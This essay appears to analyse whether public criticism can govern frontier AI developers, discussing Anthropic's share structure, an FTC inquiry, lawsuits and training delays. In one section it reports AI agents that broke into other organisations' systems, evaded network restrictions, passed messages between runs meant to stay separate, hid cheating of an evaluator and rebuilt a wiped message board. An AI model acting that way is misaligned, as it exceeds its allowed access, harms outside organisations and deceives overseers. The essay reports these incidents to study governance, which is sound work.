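Critics got Anthropic to reveal the limits on Claude Fable 5 within about a day, without a regulator. The episode supports the strongest claim for public criticism, that it and the sanctions that follow from it are enough to govern AI developers. But the fault was in a product on sale, did little lasting damage and was cheap to fix.

Criticism can be enough only if four conditions hold. People outside the developer must be able to see its errors, critics must notice them in time, society must be able to survive them and recover, and somebody must be able to make the developer change course. Pressure can come from customers, investors and staff as well as officials. The surname box at the benefits office meets all four conditions. Anyone can see the error message, applicants find the fault within days, back payments can make up for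 most of the harm, and the town council can order a repair.

### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but its chief executive concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A developer also can't disclose what it has missed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel, set up by the UN General Assembly, on OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal training and testing. The agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance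 until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Publicity about OpenAI helped uncover errors at Anthropic, but only Anthropic could search those records.

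### Errors that nobody could put right

Popper's advice to change one thing at a time and watch the results works only if people can undo their mistakes. They can undo most faults in a chatbot, but not some of the harms that developers themselves warn about. Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. These are personal guesses. If the true risk is tiny, nearly all of AI's errors are survivable and criticism has time to work. But if Hubinger is about right, there is a substantial chance of an error that kills everyone, which criticism could not correct afterward.

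Very large harms also weaken the threat behind criticism, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a training run has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 billion. If it counted only its own losses, it would refuse to spend $50 billion on removing the danger, even though this would prevent four times as much expected damage. Insurers might normally charge the developer for the risk, but Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

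One reply is that the people in charge would die too, so they have the best possible reason to be careful. This would raise *V*, the amount they would willingly spend on safety for its own sake. But someone who believes their company is more careful than its competitors can take the risk seriously and still conclude it should stay in the race.

### Errors that critics notice too late

Criticism prevents a harm only if:

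time to notice + time to persuade + time to repair < time until the harm

For Fable's hidden limits, the left-hand side came to about two days. Companies took up to seven months after the audit to release better face recognition software, and people kept using the faulty versions in the meantime. In the OpenAI case, understanding the problem alone took about two months, and by then the agents had broken into another company.

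Developers can now release new models within weeks of each other. If reviewers need 90 days to study a model and the developer releases a new one every 30, the review will come out at the same time as the model's third successor. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report appeared in May, and Fable 5 went on sale the next month. A late review can't prevent damage the old model has already done, but it can still be useful if the new model shares the old one's faults or the developer is still using the same weak test.

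Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build each system and how long they take to check it. Readers could then see whether developers were building faster than they could check. They also point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a preset limit, so that nobody has to win an argument for stopping during a crisis.

### Shareholders without control

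Investors have made companies change in other industries, so Anthropic's decision to go public might seem to give its critics a new way to influence it. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and buyers in the offering paid about $93.5 billion for them, according to Anthropic (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies paid another $26 billion for shares that normally carry no votes.

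The buyers of Anthropic's shares got almost no control. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which explains the company's October filing, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. That share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. If every other voting shareholder demanded a safety audit, they would have 49.9% and lose. Their votes could change the result only if the founders could not agree among themselves, because the special share then votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' control ends once the company that owns the special share has had fewer than three of them left for 90 days.

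The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors and have no financial interest in the company, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Critics could try to persuade the trustees, who include a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and the head of a health charity. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

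There is a good argument for limiting shareholders' power, because they may want the company to go faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors price speed more often than risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Founders with a firm majority of votes can delay a profitable model without fearing a shareholder revolt. But they can also ignore a shareholder campaign about safety, so the arrangement depends on their judgement.

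Shareholders can still sell their shares. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. This threat is weaker because all seven have pledged to give away most of their shares. The share price also depends mainly on expected profits, and a dangerous model may be very profitable.

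### A lawsuit and a federal inquiry

Courts can order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to prevent the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Amodei's 25% estimate and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also lists incidents, including an attempt by AI agents to hack a university's digital library and a model's false report to the Philadelphia police.

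The nonprofits rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits consider it unlawful to develop superintelligence or let AI systems improve themselves, among other practices. When the article appeared the next day, no court had ruled and no company had responded. The nonprofits will struggle to win because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry under a general business law.

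In September, paying chatbot users made the opposite complaint in another lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies therefore risk being sued as a cartel for promising one another to be careful and as a danger to the public for pressing on.

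Unlike outside critics, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It also asked for marketing materials. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the demands to growing public concern about frontier models. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company published its plans to sell shares.

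The inquiry is about consumer protection. The FTC can act if a company misled its customers about its safeguards, but no federal statute specifies how safe a frontier model has to be. If a developer honestly described a reckless plan, the agency might have little basis to act.

Other parts of the government may have more power over models than they usually exercise. Swenson writes that President Trump has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has not regulated the technology, although Democrats who won control of Congress in November want to. Yet Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. If so, officials can take a model off the market, but critics still have to persuade them to do it.

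### Six weeks that bought two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

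Outsiders began to assess the decision within a day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought its model put the figure slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic has stopped one training run while its research continues.

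Anthropic made a second promise in the same announcement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period can achieve more than a single delay because it applies again to every new model, and slower research on one model also holds up the next. Lifland gives median estimates for both lengths, assuming that the rule stays in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research:

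| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. They also recalled that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" from pacing, roughly three to six times as long as the 126-day delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now wrote that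 Amodei was offering to slow to 85.

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland and Häggström both want a much more drastic slowdown than Amodei does. The estimates also cover only part of the delay's purpose. Six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of a model even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later.

Still, within two days people with no access to Anthropic had quantified its decision, compared it with the alternatives and judged it inadequate. But Anthropic had already decided how long to wait and what to keep doing in the meantime, and no outsider could make it wait longer. If the company resumes training early, its critics can publish another post. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything.

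Earlier criticism may have contributed to the delay. In July, employees of frontier AI companies had called for ways to pace development, and the lawsuit was less than three weeks old. Amodei presented the delay as a first step towards the laws he wants, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the pressure mattered. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

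### Do developers owe their critics an answer?

Some critics don't demand control over AI developers, but argue that anyone getting rich by building a machine they believe might kill everyone should at least debate a serious opponent in public. They think high stakes give people more to explain away rather than making them honest with themselves. Having to face the strongest opposing case would make it harder for a leader to explain away the risks.

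Defenders of the companies reply that a chief executive doesn't need to answer each objection in person if the company's researchers are working on the problem. They add that a leader could debate well and then change nothing. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that debate is enough, though it is weak grounds for refusing to debate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to say in public who inside the organization can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. To make empty answers harder to give, they want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested. The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A developer could publish all this next week without asking its competitors.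 But they call publication only the first step, to be followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a system, and then by law.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) gives critics a larger role. Almost every developer promises to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that requires, so companies have no settled standard to follow. People work out what it requires partly by challenging decisions, which keeps bringing in interests that the decision-makers had overlooked. Company-run consultations are a poor substitute. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, but in such exercises the company usually decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

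Cohen and Suzor think that useful challenges depend on people being able to organise, on a separation of powers, and on information that does not come from the company. Lawmakers would have to create some of these conditions, so this is an argument that criticism is necessary but not enough. Criticism also works best for decisions that people can revisit. If half the public wants a model released on Monday and half never wants it released, somebody has to decide by Monday even though people still disagree.

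### Inspectors and laws

Embedded evaluators can see much of what public critics cannot. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development, but both want the law to require every frontier developer to admit them. An evaluator who finds a danger may still have no power to stop it.

The case for binding law rests mainly on competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employee petition, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A law that binds all the companies relieves some of this pressure. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $10 billion if it acted alone, because customers would move to its competitors, but only $2 billion if everyone had to wait. If the developer expects to lose $3 billion from criticism by refusing to delay, it will resist delaying alone but accept a delay that applies to everyone. The law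 would make criticism more effective by lowering *R*, the cost of doing what the critics ask.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, how fast AI may improve AI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under the proposal, the government could block a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally, through an administrative process with clear rules. Anthropic's draft bill from six weeks earlier would have required the government to persuade a court first. The new position is closer to what the bill's critics had asked for, though it is still a set of principles rather than a bill Congress could pass.

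Officials would have to judge risks that scientists cannot yet measure well. Lifland expects their decisions to be disputed but still prefers this to letting companies weigh the dangers of their own products. A harder problem is that a national law does not bind other countries. Amodei thinks a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. Such agreements are difficult, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

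### Criticism of the most open company

Criticism that falls hardest on the most open companies could make a dangerous industry more secretive. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that people were attacking OpenAI too much because its products and statements were so widely available. He feared that other companies would learn to say less about the dangers of AI, and that the public would understand those dangers less well.

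The nonprofits' lawsuit makes this worry more concrete because it uses executives' frank warnings as evidence against their companies. Lawyers might now advise chief executives to keep such estimates private.

But Critch also wrote that OpenAI had behaved as its public statements had led him to expect. A year later, Piper revealed the exit agreements that had kept former employees quiet, which suggests that it is risky to go easy on a company because it seems open. Critch supported free speech, peaceful protest and strict regulation. His argument is best read as advice to apply the same standard to every developer, including those that have published too little to quote.

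### Preparing for the errors that get through

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They focus on the resilience of society rather than on developers, and call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is safer whichever company's model was responsible, even if nobody predicted the attack.

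Resilience helps a society survive more errors, which gives criticism more time to work. It also helps against models from developers that ignore their critics or are outside a country's jurisdiction. But preparation has limits. Backup systems can keep a hospital running through a week of disruption, but they would be little use against an engineered disease that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, or an AI system that people could no longer shut down. The less likely such disasters are, the more resilience can replace control over developers.

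### What critics and officials do for each other

The FTC's inquiry shows why treating criticism and formal oversight as alternatives can be misleading. Reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems alerted the agency, which could then demand documents that no reporter could get. If the case reaches court, some of those documents may become public and give critics new facts.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a particular test before staff use a new model, and an embedded evaluator discovers that the company skipped it. If the evaluator is allowed to publish this, critics can explain why it matters and ask the responsible agency to act. They need the published framework to show that the developer broke a promise, and nobody outside the company would know about the skipped test without the evaluator. If no agency could impose a penalty, the developer could apologise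 and skip the test again.

Critics need to watch officials too. An agency may come to rely on the companies it supervises for information, or avoid a fight with a politically popular firm. Outsiders can notice this only if the agency publishes the reasons for its decisions. The groups that asked to see the White House's unpublished security framework therefore had good reason to ask, even if the framework was sound.

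Stronger oversight could also make critics less active. According to the reanalysis of the Indonesian road experiment, villagers' scrutiny reduced missing money only where nobody expected an audit. If people stop looking for faults in a frontier model because the government has approved it, inspectors will have to find those faults without the public's help.
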